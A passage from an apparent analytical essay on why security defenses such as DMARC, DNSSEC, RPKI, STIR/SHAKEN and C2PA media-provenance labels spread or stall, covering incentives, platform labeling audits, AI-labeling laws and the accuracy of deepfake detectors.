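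The comparison doesn't prove that only a law can bring enforcement. DHS dealt with about a hundred agencies that had IT departments and couldn't choose their regulator, while Google's rules reach senders of every kind worldwide. Azad reports that 76.4% of .gov domains publish a DMARC record and takes this as evidence that mandates work, but 84.0% of .edu domains also publish one, and the federal order doesn't bind universities. Having an IT department may matter as much as having a mandate, at least for publishing a record.

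The federal order also had a second deadline, which the sender rules lacked, but a private company could set one too. Google could announce a date after which bulk senders must enforce DMARC on the domains they use for mass mailings, where mailing lists are rarely an issue. Some honest senders would make mistakes, and Gmail users would miss mail they wanted and blame Gmail. DHS didn't face that problem, because when an agency's mail bounced, people blamed the agency.

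## Secure naming, routing and caller ID, and the view that some defenses need law or subsidy

The federal order on DMARC worked as well as it did partly because the agencies couldn't choose their regulator. People who hold the fourth view think some defenses never spread far without such an authority or someone willing to pay. They argue that spam filters and HTTPS are a biased sample, because both are well known for having spread. Anyone who studies only those two will see that both became free and easy to get, and may conclude that such tools spread, without checking how many free tools didn't. Trammell calls HTTPS "a rare, eventual success story" and compares it with three other optional defenses that were struggling in 2018.

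The complaint is fair, but a list of failures can also mislead, because it depends on when it is written. A list from 2013 would have included HTTPS, and Trammell's included a defense for internet routing that now covers most routes.

The best argument for the fourth view is that the company doing the work gets little of the benefit. A company that signs its phone calls mostly protects other companies' customers, and a mistake can block its own legitimate calls. Its customers can't see the difference and won't pay extra for it. Making the tool free still leaves the work and the risk, which can be enough to keep adoption below the level at which it would spread on its own. In that case, companies need a penalty or a payment from outside, because waiting won't get them to adopt the defense.

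### Signed names and a discount of 28 cents

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into the numeric address of a server, so an attacker who forges its answers can send visitors to the wrong machine. DNSSEC lets the owner of a name sign its DNS records. The organization that runs the level above, such as .com, vouches for the owner's key, in a chain that leads up to one key for the whole system. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, can check the signatures and return an error if one is wrong.

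Engineers proposed DNSSEC in 1997. *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), from APNIC, the internet address registry for Asia and the Pacific, puts checking by resolvers at 36% in 2025 but names with a complete DNSSEC chain at 7%. CircleID argues that the 7% is the real measure of adoption because it reflects the choices of name owners, while the 36% mostly reflects those of their visitors' internet providers.

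Signing was much more common in a few countries. *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment* (Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues, 2017) reported that about 1% of names ending in .com, .net or .org had signing keys at the end of 2016, compared with 51.6% for the Dutch ending, .nl, and 46.7% for the Swedish one, .se. The registries that run the Dutch and Swedish endings had offered discounts to registrars, the companies that sell names to the public. The Dutch registry took €0.28 a year off its fee for each correctly signed name, and the Swedish one took off 10 kronor, about $1.10. Both registries tested the signed names every day, and a registrar with too many errors could lose the discount. At the Dutch rate, a registrar with 100,000 names would save €28,000 a year, probably enough to pay for automating the signatures.

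The Netherlands and Sweden might have led anyway, since their registries had helped to develop DNSSEC and its software. But Chung and colleagues also studied individual registrars. Loopia, a Swedish company, completed DNSSEC only for .se names, and KPN, a Dutch one, only for .nl names. When the researchers bought .com names from them, both companies published keys automatically but didn't send a fingerprint of the key to the .com registry, which resolvers need to check the signatures. Both did so when the researchers asked. National enthusiasm and lack of skill don't easily explain this, because each company finished the job without being asked only where it got a discount.

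SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion* adds the Czech Republic and Norway to the countries with discounts and more than half of names signed. SIDN runs .nl and is praising its own policy, but the Norwegian case is informative. Norway's registry paid its discount for about two years, trained registrars, and told them they could sign names without asking each customer. The share of signed names jumped within months and stayed up after the payments ended. So a temporary subsidy may be enough if it pays for a change that nobody has a reason to undo. The discounts came from registries, not governments, so the outside incentive doesn't have to be a law.

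APNIC offers a rival explanation: DNSSEC is still too much trouble and needs an equivalent of Let's Encrypt. A domain owner often has to copy the key's fingerprint from one company's website to another's. When Chung and colleagues sent their fingerprint to one registrar by web chat, an employee attached it to a stranger's domain by mistake. Registries in several countries, including Switzerland and the Czech Republic, now fetch the fingerprint automatically. But .com, with 42% of all domain names, can't do this until ICANN, which oversees the domain name system, approves it.

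Automation would help, but the older data suggest it won't be enough. Cloudflare offered DNSSEC free to the owners of about 1.6 million names, and by the end of 2016 only 1.9% had turned it on. About four in ten of those never passed the fingerprint to their registrar. Even if all of them had, the share with working DNSSEC would have been only 1.9%. Owners who don't care about DNSSEC need someone else to turn it on for them, as hosting companies did with HTTPS.

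They may also be right not to care much. HTTPS now gives some of the same protection, since an attacker's substitute server normally can't produce a valid certificate. Checking signatures can also be a nuisance for an internet provider. If a site's owner makes a signing mistake, that provider's customers can't reach the site while everyone else can, and they are likely to blame the provider. APNIC (2025) lists several providers that were turning off their checks, including some in Norway and South Africa.

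### How routing security passed the halfway mark

Each of the internet's tens of thousands of networks tells neighboring networks which addresses it can deliver traffic to, and they usually accept the claim. *Lowering Legal Barriers to RPKI Adoption* (Yoo and Wishnick, 2018) describes how attackers exploited this in April 2018 to divert traffic meant for Amazon's domain name service and steal about $150,000 in cryptocurrency.

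Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of a block of internet addresses publish a signed record naming the network that may announce it. The five regional registries that hand out the addresses certify who holds them. Other networks can then reject announcements that contradict a record. RPKI checks only the last network listed in a route, so an attacker can still get through by inventing a path that ends at the right network.

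Under the fourth view, RPKI should have stalled, because a record is useless unless other networks check it, and they have nothing to check until records exist. In North America, checking routes also required a file from the regional registry, ARIN, whose terms made users cover ARIN's costs if something went wrong. Many companies don't let engineers accept such a clause without a legal review. The interview study *The Role of Transaction Cost Engineering in Standards Adoption* found that the terms kept some organizations from experimenting with RPKI and discouraged some engineers, who didn't want to involve the lawyers, from proposing it.

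Yoo and Wishnick say the clause discourages adoption but usually doesn't prevent it. ARIN's members had already agreed to a similar clause to get their addresses. The other four registries let software developers include their files in the download, so an engineer who installed the most popular checking program got the files for every region except North America. ARIN loosened its terms in 2019 and 2022, according to *Progress Report on Legal Barriers to RPKI Adoption* (Yoo, 2023).

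RPKI still grew without a general law requiring it, which counts against the view that such defenses need one. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024) reports that by May 2024 signed records covered most routes in IPv4, the older address format, which still carries much of the internet's traffic. *Routing Security Update* (Gorman, 2026) puts coverage in April 2026 at 61.7% for IPv4 and 65.5% for the newer format, IPv6.

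The large carriers probably made the biggest difference. AT&T began dropping routes that contradicted a record in February 2019 (ARIN, *Overcoming Legal Barriers*, 2019), and nearly all of the biggest carriers now do the same. Once they did, publishing a record protected the holder's own addresses right away, even if small networks did nothing. Testart and Wolff (2025), in *The Role of RIRs in RPKI Adoption*, cite an August 2023 incident in which fewer than 15% of monitoring points saw most of the bad routes. Goldberg's simulation, in which a handful of early adopters drew in most other networks, had suggested something like this could happen.

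The registries also took over most of the work. Engineers once had to generate their own keys, but 98% of the organizations signed up for RPKI at ARIN now let ARIN run the system. ARIN offered holders of old addresses a flat fee of $200 if they signed a contract by the end of 2023, which made them eligible for RPKI. Gorman also credits service providers that require their customers to publish records, a private requirement similar to Gmail's. As with email, some organizations do only the minimum, and about 15% of those registered for RPKI at ARIN have never created a record.

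Governments had some influence too. Testart and Wolff interviewed about a dozen network engineers, mostly in North America. One said RPKI had "no business impact", so the company's board would never have discussed it if the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, hadn't proposed rules on it. Another had a customer in a country whose government demanded an RPKI record. The engineers had all pushed for RPKI in their organizations, so they can describe what helped them but not why others never started.

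China's national registry raised coverage of Chinese routes from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. The registry is a state body and the biggest Chinese carriers are state-owned, so whether or not there was a formal order, this was hardly the result of thousands of networks choosing freely. But the increase came two years after coverage in the rest of the world had passed 50%.

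RPKI is therefore a counterexample to the strong form of the fourth view, that defenses like this stay little used without law or subsidy. A weaker form, that voluntary adoption is slow and uneven, still holds. RPKI took twelve years from the 2012 standard to cover half of routes, and the networks that lag are those with the least to gain and the fewest staff. In North America, Testart and Wolff found RPKI records for 30% of the IPv4 addresses held by the largest tenth of networks and 18% of those held by the smallest tenth.

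### Caller ID after the TRACED Act

For years a caller with a cheap internet phone service could make almost any number appear on the recipient's screen. STIR/SHAKEN, a pair of technical standards, does for phone calls roughly what DKIM does for email. The caller's phone company signs each call and grades how much it knows about the call's origin. An A means it knows the customer and knows that the customer has the right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but not whether they have that right, and a C means it knows only where the call entered its network. The recipient's phone company checks the signature. Older switching equipment can't carry the signature, so calls that pass through it lose theirs.

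Phone companies have little reason of their own to authenticate caller ID, so Congress passed the TRACED Act in December 2019 to make them do it. The FCC then ordered them to use STIR/SHAKEN on the internet-based parts of their networks by June 30, 2021, and gave small companies more time.

Five years later, fewer than half of calls arrive with a signature. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 47.5% do, the highest share the company has recorded: 33.8% with an A attestation, 5.7% with a B and 8.0% with a C. TransNexus sells call-signing products and collects its data from its customers, so the national figure may differ. TNS (2026), another vendor, found that 85% of traffic between the largest American carriers was signed in 2025, but only 17.5% of traffic between smaller ones, which have been slower to replace old equipment. The mandate didn't cover that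 equipment, so a company could comply and still pass on unsigned calls.

A phone company can't refuse unsigned calls because so many legitimate calls are unsigned. Bob had the same problem with Alice's unsigned email.

The effect on illegal calls looks small. YouMail, a call-blocking company, counted about 58 billion robocalls (automated calls) in the United States in 2019 and about 53 billion in 2024. These totals include welcome calls, such as pharmacy reminders. An FCC (2025) document cites YouMail's figure of about 14 robocalls per person per month in early 2025. Complaint data are more encouraging. In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* describes the 906,622 informal complaints the FCC received from 2020 to 2024 as a significant decrease. But people may complain less because they have stopped answering unknown numbers or no longer expect anyone to act.

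TNS's *Mind the STIR/SHAKEN gap* (2023) reports that the share of unwanted robocalls coming from the seven largest carriers fell from 8% in the first half of 2022 to 2% a year later, and credits STIR/SHAKEN for the drop. But if TNS is right, 92% of unwanted robocalls already came from other companies before the drop, so the mandate had the most effect on carriers that were the source of few of those calls.

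Many unwanted calls now carry valid signatures. A robocaller can rent real numbers from an internet phone company, which can then truthfully give the calls an A attestation. The FCC (2025) admitted in December that bad actors had used such companies to get around its rules and "continue to bombard consumers with robocalls". TransNexus publishes a monthly list of the companies whose signed calls include the highest share of robocalls. As with DMARC, a valid signature doesn't prove that the sender is honest, and it doesn't protect against a scammer who uses a cloned voice and calls from a number they control.

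Investigators can still use signatures to trace a call to the company that let it onto the phone network. The FCC (2026) proposed in May to tighten the standards for signing and to cut off companies that enable illegal calls. If it adopts the plan, phone companies will have to care whether their customers are honest, which the 2021 deadline didn't require.

The mandate got big carriers to sign calls, perhaps more thoroughly than they would have otherwise, but it hasn't yet provided much protection. Its results are weak evidence about mandates in general, because it left a large gap for old equipment and for a long time did little to punish careless signing. The federal DMARC order, which had a deadline for enforcement, did better.

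### Why some defenses stall

Who benefits from a defense only partly explains whether it stalls. Caller ID fits the idea that defenses stall when they benefit someone other than the adopter, but HTTPS spread even though it mostly benefits visitors. The idea also doesn't explain why RPKI has overtaken DNSSEC, since both protect the adopter's own name or addresses.

What people notice also matters. Everyone sees spam and Chrome's "Not secure" label, but a visitor can't tell whether a site's name has a signature, and users notice nothing when RPKI stops a bad route. One of the engineers Testart and Wolff interviewed called this "proving the negative". Mistakes are very visible. Kentik reports that North Korea knocked its whole tiny internet offline with a faulty RPKI record. An engineer deciding whether to adopt either defense can easily imagine causing an outage, but not the attack the defense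 would prevent.

Having a gatekeeper that can push others to adopt a defense seems to matter most, though half a dozen cases are too few to be sure. Browser makers pushed site owners to adopt HTTPS, and RPKI spread quickly after a few carriers began dropping bad routes. Browser makers could have encouraged DNSSEC in a similar way by supporting DANE, which relies on it, but they didn't. For caller ID, no American phone company is in a position to refuse unsigned calls.

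Gatekeepers also need a motive. Carriers had one from the start, because dropping bad routes protects their own customers from outages. Most domain registrars had no such reason to sign domain names, so the Dutch and Swedish registries offered them a financial incentive of about a euro a year or less per name.

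## Could labels showing where media came from spread as HTTPS did?

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, has called deepfakes (realistic fakes of people or events) "a solvable problem" and compared the solution to HTTPS. If a bank's website loaded without HTTPS, Bores told Fortune, "You would instantly be suspect." In the same way, people could learn to distrust a video with no signed record of where it came from. A blog post written in reply, flyingpenguin's *Cryptographic Provenance of C2PA Ain’t Gonna Stop Deepfakes*, argues that the comparison fails at nearly every point.

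The standard under debate comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Microsoft, Adobe, Meta and OpenAI. Its labels appear to users as Content Credentials. The standard is open, and a company that runs an image generator can label every picture by default, so its customers have nothing to install. If free tools and defaults can get everyone to adopt a standard, this is a promising start.

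### How a signed label works

A C2PA label is a manifest, a record that travels with the file. Suppose an AI image generator makes a picture of a flooded street:

1. The generator writes down some facts about the picture, such as which tool made it and when.
2. It computes a hash of the picture, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the image, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a private key that only the company holds.
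4. It attaches the signed record to the file, along with a certificate identifying the signer. It can also store a copy elsewhere.
5. Anyone with the right software can later compute the hash again, check the signature, and see whether the signer is on a list of trusted ones.

If the hash or the signature doesn't match, someone changed the picture or the record after signing. If both match but the signer isn't on the list, the manifest is valid but not trusted. A camera can follow the same steps when it takes a photo, and an editing program can add a record of what it changed.

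In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a study by C2PA co-founder Microsoft, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress that a valid manifest doesn't prove that a picture is truthful. It identifies who vouches for the file, but viewers still have to decide whether to believe them, as they do with a website that uses HTTPS.

### A mark in the picture itself

Anyone can delete a manifest, and the picture will look the same without it. An invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is part of the picture. One program changes the image data too slightly for people to notice, and another looks for the pattern of changes. Designers can make the pattern survive some kinds of editing. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as Google's partners in this work. OpenAI's tool could find a SynthID mark in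 the fake video of the bear cub because of that partnership.

A manifest no longer matches an image that someone has altered, so it reveals tampering. A robust watermark may survive someone repainting half the image, so finding one shows only that an AI tool was involved at some point. A watermark also holds much less information than a manifest, sometimes just a tracking number.

Companies have a reason to keep their watermark detectors private. If anyone can use a detector, an attacker can edit a picture slightly, test it, and repeat until the detector finds nothing. Young and colleagues call this an oracle attack and advise companies to add safeguards, such as a second watermark, before making a detector public. They also cite a 2024 contest whose winners removed nearly all the invisible watermarks with little damage to the images.

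Each method makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. If someone strips the manifest, a checker can use the number in the watermark to find the stored copy. Young and colleagues think this combination gives the most reliable results, but they expect that sophisticated attackers, such as governments, could defeat it.

### Two audits of five platforms

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested how often platforms show these labels. Over three weeks in autumn 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labeled the largest share, 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label pictures from their own generators, and TikTok labeled videos made with its in-app tool but no other AI videos.

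Meta, Pinterest and TikTok would not comment on the record, but they didn't dispute the findings and described labeling as a work in progress. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI didn't reply. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and is one of the main people behind C2PA, conceded that many platforms read the labels but don't always show them to users. Parsons expected more platforms to show them in the coming months.

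In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved, and Google was attaching C2PA records more consistently. Indicator used different posts in the two tests, so some of the improvement may come from the choice of material.

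These were easy cases because they came from companies that had promised to mark their output and went to platforms that had promised to label it. Someone trying to deceive would have picked a tool that leaves no mark, so the share of deceptive AI posts that get a label is probably lower than these shares.

David Evan Harris of UC Berkeley told Indicator that the results confirm that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously." Harris helped write California's law on AI labels, so he is not neutral, and his judgment is a little too harsh. The companies had kept some of their promises, and most were doing more five months later. But two years after their first promises, the best platforms still missed a third of the easy cases.

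### Where the label gets lost

A label has to survive every step between the generator and the viewer. The picture of the flooded street might never get one, because some tools don't add any. Others add a different kind. Indicator found that Meta didn't seem to attach C2PA records to images from its meta.ai site, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Meta instead used an older label from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, which is an unsigned note in the file that anyone can change.

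The label can also disappear before anyone posts the picture. A screenshot is a new file without the original's manifest, and software that resizes or compresses pictures may drop the manifest too. Indicator found that the device used to upload a picture affected whether it got a label.

Then the platform has to accept the file with its label intact. *Digital Provenance*, a summary by the technology consultancy Rubinlake, reports that a June 2026 test of nine major platforms found only three that accepted signed files automatically. On the others, obstacles included file-size limits and old publishing software.

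A platform also has to look for the right kind of label. The IPTC compared what each platform in Indicator's March audit had recognized:

| Platform | AI posts labeled | Whose output it recognized |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All of Google's and OpenAI's, none of Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, none of Meta's |
| TikTok | About 33% | None of Meta's |
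| Instagram | 14% | Some of Meta's |

If Google's Gemini had made the picture of the flooded street, LinkedIn would have labeled it but Pinterest would not. The reverse would have been true of a picture from Meta's generator. Google and OpenAI both used C2PA, but Pinterest could read only OpenAI's simpler version. Instagram seemed to look only for the older IPTC label. The two best platforms' scores suggest that each labeled nearly everything from two of the three companies and almost nothing from the third.

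The mismatch between formats is encouraging in one way, because it is an ordinary engineering problem. The IPTC recommends that every generator attach both kinds of label. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to adopt C2PA immediately and lack only the will.

Even a platform that reads the label may use it only internally, and a viewer who sees the label may not know what it means. Losses at each step add up quickly. If, for illustration, each of five steps kept 80% of labels, only about a third would reach the viewer.

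Labels can also mislead. Someone could use an AI editor to change an unimportant corner of a genuine protest photo, then post it. The photo's record would accurately show AI editing, but if the platform reduced that to "made with AI," many viewers would dismiss a real event. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attacks" for tricks that make real media look fake or fake media look real. They suggest that checking tools should show which part of a picture was edited. They also recommend showing the public only results that are very likely to be right, which would mean fewer but more reliable labels.

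### Does the comparison with HTTPS hold?

HTTPS had recognized authorities that issued certificates, and C2PA now has some too. Kaye and Dixon (2025), in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a report for the World Privacy Forum, note that in June 2025 C2PA opened a program to approve them. But a website's certificate proves only that its holder controls a domain, which a program can check in seconds. A C2PA certificate has to show that the software or device that wrote the record can be trusted. This is fairly easy for an online generator, whose key stays on a company's servers, but a camera's owner might extract its key and sign anything with it. Young and colleagues conclude that records from ordinary offline cameras can't be fully trusted unless the camera keeps its key in secure hardware. Newer versions of the standard give certificates a security level, so a platform can treat a well-protected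 camera differently from a poorly protected one.

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They found that the specifications don't meet their claimed security goals, and they consider the system unreliable for high-stakes uses. The criticism is serious, but engineers can revise the specifications, and early versions of web encryption had serious flaws too.

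A commenter on the flyingpenguin post raised a problem that may be harder to fix. A website's certificate only has to be trustworthy during a visit, but people may want to check a news photo's signature twenty years later. By then, computers might be fast enough to break the old keys, so a forger could make fake historical photos with valid signatures.

The five platforms in Indicator's audits are gatekeepers of a sort, because they decide what billions of people see next to a picture. But they have less reason to act than browser makers did. Browser makers put "Not secure" warnings on other people's websites, whereas platforms would be putting warnings on their own users' posts and, in the case of Google and Meta, on the output of their own generators. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at UC Berkeley, told Indicator that AI disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms."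 Still, YouTube has begun to label AI videos automatically, according to *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026).

Most of the web stayed unencrypted for years after the payment card industry required HTTPS of everyone who took cards, so the flyingpenguin post is wrong to credit that rule for the success of HTTPS. The post is right that nobody has a similar hold over people who make videos, but that may not matter much. Bores also worries that "the creator has to attach" a label. Hosting companies solved the same problem for HTTPS by turning it on for their customers, and phone and camera makers could do the same for labels. Google's Pixel 10 and some recent Nikon, Leica and Canon cameras can already sign what they record.

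The comparison with HTTPS is weak because a missing AI label doesn't hurt the person who posts the picture. Browsers showed "Not secure" next to the name of a shop without HTTPS, so its owner had a reason to get a certificate and no reason to hide it. Someone who keeps a label identifying a picture as AI-made may lose viewers' trust, and loses nothing by removing it.

C2PA can mark synthetic media or vouch for genuine media. Deceivers will try to avoid the first kind of mark, but honest photographers will want the second, just as honest shops want HTTPS. Bores's comparison fits the second use much better. Young and colleagues expect attention to shift toward that use, and write that as AI media becomes more common, the priority must be "certifying reality itself."

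Signing real photos helps expose fakes only if a missing signature is evidence that a photo is fake. At present it is almost no evidence, because hardly any honest photos are signed. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 pictures on a platform are deceptive fakes and that none of the fakes has a camera's signature. If cameras sign 5% of the honest pictures, about 950 pictures have no signature, and 10 of those are fakes. A missing signature then raises the chance that a picture is fake from 1% to about 1.05%. If cameras sign 95% of the honest pictures, the chance rises to about 17%, which might justify a second look, though about five out of six unsigned pictures would still be honest.

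Chrome began asking users for permission to load unencrypted pages only after at least 95% of page loads were encrypted. The web could reach that level in about five years because owners can add encryption to old sites. But cameras can't go back and sign photos from 1995, and many people keep their phones for years. A general warning on unsigned pictures is therefore a long way off, and it would be a bad idea today.

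It would also hurt people with good reasons not to sign. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical documentary filmmaker who captures evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. Information embedded in the footage could identify her, even though she never used AI. C2PA records can include where a picture was taken and details about who took it. The standard calls for creators to opt in and allows some details to be removed, but Kaye and Dixon point out that companies building products on it could override this. They also write that C2PA's own study of possible harms includes forced suppression of speech. If viewers came to distrust unsigned footage, a witness would have to choose between being believed and staying anonymous.

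A narrower version of Bores's idea avoids most of these problems. People would be suspicious of a bank's site without HTTPS because they know that banks use it. A news agency could similarly announce that it signs every photo it publishes. An unsigned photo with the agency's name would then be suspect, and nobody else's photos would be affected. DMARC does something similar for email by telling recipients which domains authenticate their mail. The flyingpenguin post concedes that signed media is useful to newsrooms, courts and banks. The agency would need staff and software to keep the signature intact from the camera to the reader, which journalists quoted in Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* say is difficult in practice.

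Labels would not help someone whose face appears in a fake pornographic video. Bores acknowledges that even a clearly labeled fake can do real damage.

### Laws that end the voluntary period

Meta, LinkedIn and Google made public promises about AI labels in 2024, and in May that year OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* announced that the company was joining C2PA's steering committee. The Center for Data Innovation's *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024) argued that governments should promote voluntary C2PA labels for all media, human-made or not, rather than require labels on AI media, because labeling AI media alone wouldn't solve problems such as disinformation.

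Governments have mostly chosen to require labels. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Companies that provide AI generators must mark their output in a form that software can detect. Organizations that use the generators must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. A late amendment gave generators on the market before August 2 until December 2 to start marking their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

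The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to show how they will comply with its legal requirement to mark AI-generated content. The requirement applies whether or not they sign. Garina (2026) writes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the code asks for several kinds of marking at once, because no single technique meets all of the law's requirements, and that companies that don't sign may face more scrutiny. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among them. Meta signed but warned that too many labels could end up "overwhelming people," according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days*.

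Article 50 leaves a large gap because, under the draft guidelines Garina describes, a platform that only hosts other people's AI media generally has no duty to disclose it. The article requires OpenAI to mark a picture but doesn't require Instagram to show the mark, and much of the loss in Indicator's audits happened on the platforms. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks, including deceptive AI media, but gives them more choice about how to do it.

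California's AI Transparency Act covers platforms directly. As Young and colleagues described it in January 2026, while legislators were still amending it, the Act takes effect in three stages. From August 2026, companies that provide AI generators must put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated media and offer the public a tool to detect it. From January 2027, large platforms must check media for standard provenance data, keep that data where technically feasible, and show it to users. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state must give buyers the option of embedding such data.

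The Act requires disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where feasible, but Young and colleagues object that nobody can yet make one that a skilled attacker couldn't remove. They also worry that platforms will comply by displaying any standard metadata, including the unsigned kind that anyone can edit, so a forger could write a label that looks official to viewers.

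Several Asian countries moved earlier. China requires companies that offer AI generation to mark what their tools make and to clearly label anything that could mislead the public, and it bans removing the labels. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, requires companies to tell users when realistic media comes from AI. India proposed in 2025 that labels cover a tenth of an image's area or a recording's length, and by March 2026 Indicator counted India among the places where labeling rules had passed or were about to take effect. The United States has no equivalent national law, but a Senate bill, the *AI Labeling Act* (2026), would require platforms to show AI disclosures and forbid them to remove any.

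Indicator's March audit is therefore close to the last measurement of what companies did without a legal duty in Europe or California. But the companies knew the deadlines were coming, so Google's better marking and the platforms' higher scores may have been early preparation for the law. Digital Watch's *OpenAI expands verification tools as AI slop blurs digital trust* reports that OpenAI also expanded its support for C2PA only a few months before the EU rules applied. Progress might have been slower without the laws.

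Places without such laws can still provide a partial test of whether platforms label media voluntarily. From January, a researcher could post the same pictures from accounts in California and in a state with no labeling rule, and compare what users in each place see. If the labels appear in both, the platforms may have decided that one system for everyone is cheaper, as companies sometimes do when one place has strict rules. If they appear only in California, that would be good evidence that the platforms could have shown them all along.

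## Could detectors of synthetic media spread as spam filters did?

A label on an AI-made video helps only if the people who handle the video leave it there. A detector doesn't need their cooperation, because it looks for signs of AI in the file itself. Whoever runs one can benefit immediately, even if nobody else has one. If defenses spread when they protect whoever installs them, detectors should spread as spam filters did. But spam filters were also very accurate and worked on mail that was about half spam. Detectors of synthetic media have neither advantage in most places where people want to use them.

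### What a detector learns

Developers train most detectors much as Graham trained a spam filter, on one collection of genuine items and one of fakes. The detector finds features that separate the two, then gives each new item a score between 0 and 1. By default, it usually labels anything above 0.5 as fake.

People can't see most of these features. Many image generators make a small picture and enlarge it, which leaves faint, regular patterns in the pixels. Some face-swapping tools replace only the face and leave traces where it meets the original picture. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* that detection caught 94% of the swaps from one such tool, but only about 80% of those from tools that redraw the whole frame.

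The patterns that detectors look for are specific to each generator. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) notes that they change with every release and fade when an image is resized or compressed, as websites routinely do. According to *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a detector also tends to learn what its known fakes look like and treat everything else as real, so pictures from a new generator pass as photographs. Siwei Lyu, who studies deepfake detection at the University at Buffalo, told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that detectors "become out of date if they haven't seen new data types."

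Detectors sometimes learn to treat the wrong features as signs of a fake. Many speech generators finish with a neural codec, a program that turns a compact code back into sound, and phone or messaging apps can use the same kind of program to compress real speech. A detector that relies on codec traces can therefore flag an ordinary caller as fake. Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, ran recordings through seven such codecs. One detector, whose developers had taught it to associate codec traces with fakes, had an error rate of 1% on one set of original recordings and 51% after compression, no better than chance. Abdullah and colleagues trained a new detector on each recording both with and without compression. Its average error on compressed speech was about 13%, compared with 29% for existing detectors.

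Captions, stickers and beauty filters on social media also make detectors less accurate. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, scrolling text across videos cut a detector's accuracy from 85% to 45%. Another detector's accuracy fell from 99% on a standard laboratory collection to 69% on clips from TikTok, YouTube and other platforms.

### Tests on fakes that really circulated

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected images, video and audio that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, on social media or through a nonprofit's free checking service. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nine detectors that anyone can download had scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on their developers' own test material, but scored between 0.43 and 0.63 on the new collection.

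The best commercial products did much better, with accuracy of 78% on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because when the labelers couldn't trace a recording to its source, they called it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed.

This material was hard by design, since people rarely ask for help with an obvious fake. Young and colleagues guess that good proprietary detectors might be right about 95% of the time on output that comes from known generators and hasn't been altered to evade detection. Accuracy on everything people post probably lies between these figures.

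In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on political images and videos from social media. The best of the nine commercial tools classified 93.5% of the images correctly, but four were right less than 65% of the time. A detector's age matters a lot. One from a US military research program that had since ended passed 99% of the fake images as genuine.

Accuracy is also a poor measure when most of a test collection is fake. Only four of the nine commercial tools beat a program that calls every image fake, and none of the three that could check video beat the same approach on video. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images, 79 of them fake. One general-purpose AI model called all 21 genuine photos fake and still scored 71%. The best commercial product caught 99% of the fakes but wrongly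 flagged three of the genuine photos. Another flagged none of the genuine photos but caught only 30% of the fakes.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most realistic recent test. It uses 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, each with evidence of AI use such as a fact-check or the creator's admission, and 638 genuine photos of similar subjects. Ten detectors built for the task caught 28% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the genuine photos. Eight general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, caught 52% and wrongly flagged 6% without any special training. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% and wrongly flagged 1.6%.

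Small edits are especially hard to catch. One picture in the collection had served as proof that someone had cleared a fire hazard, but AI had removed two parked vehicles from the photo. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reports on more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen tools, and most of the tools missed AI edits to real photos. The tools did better with audio, and the two best recognized AI voices even after heavy alteration.

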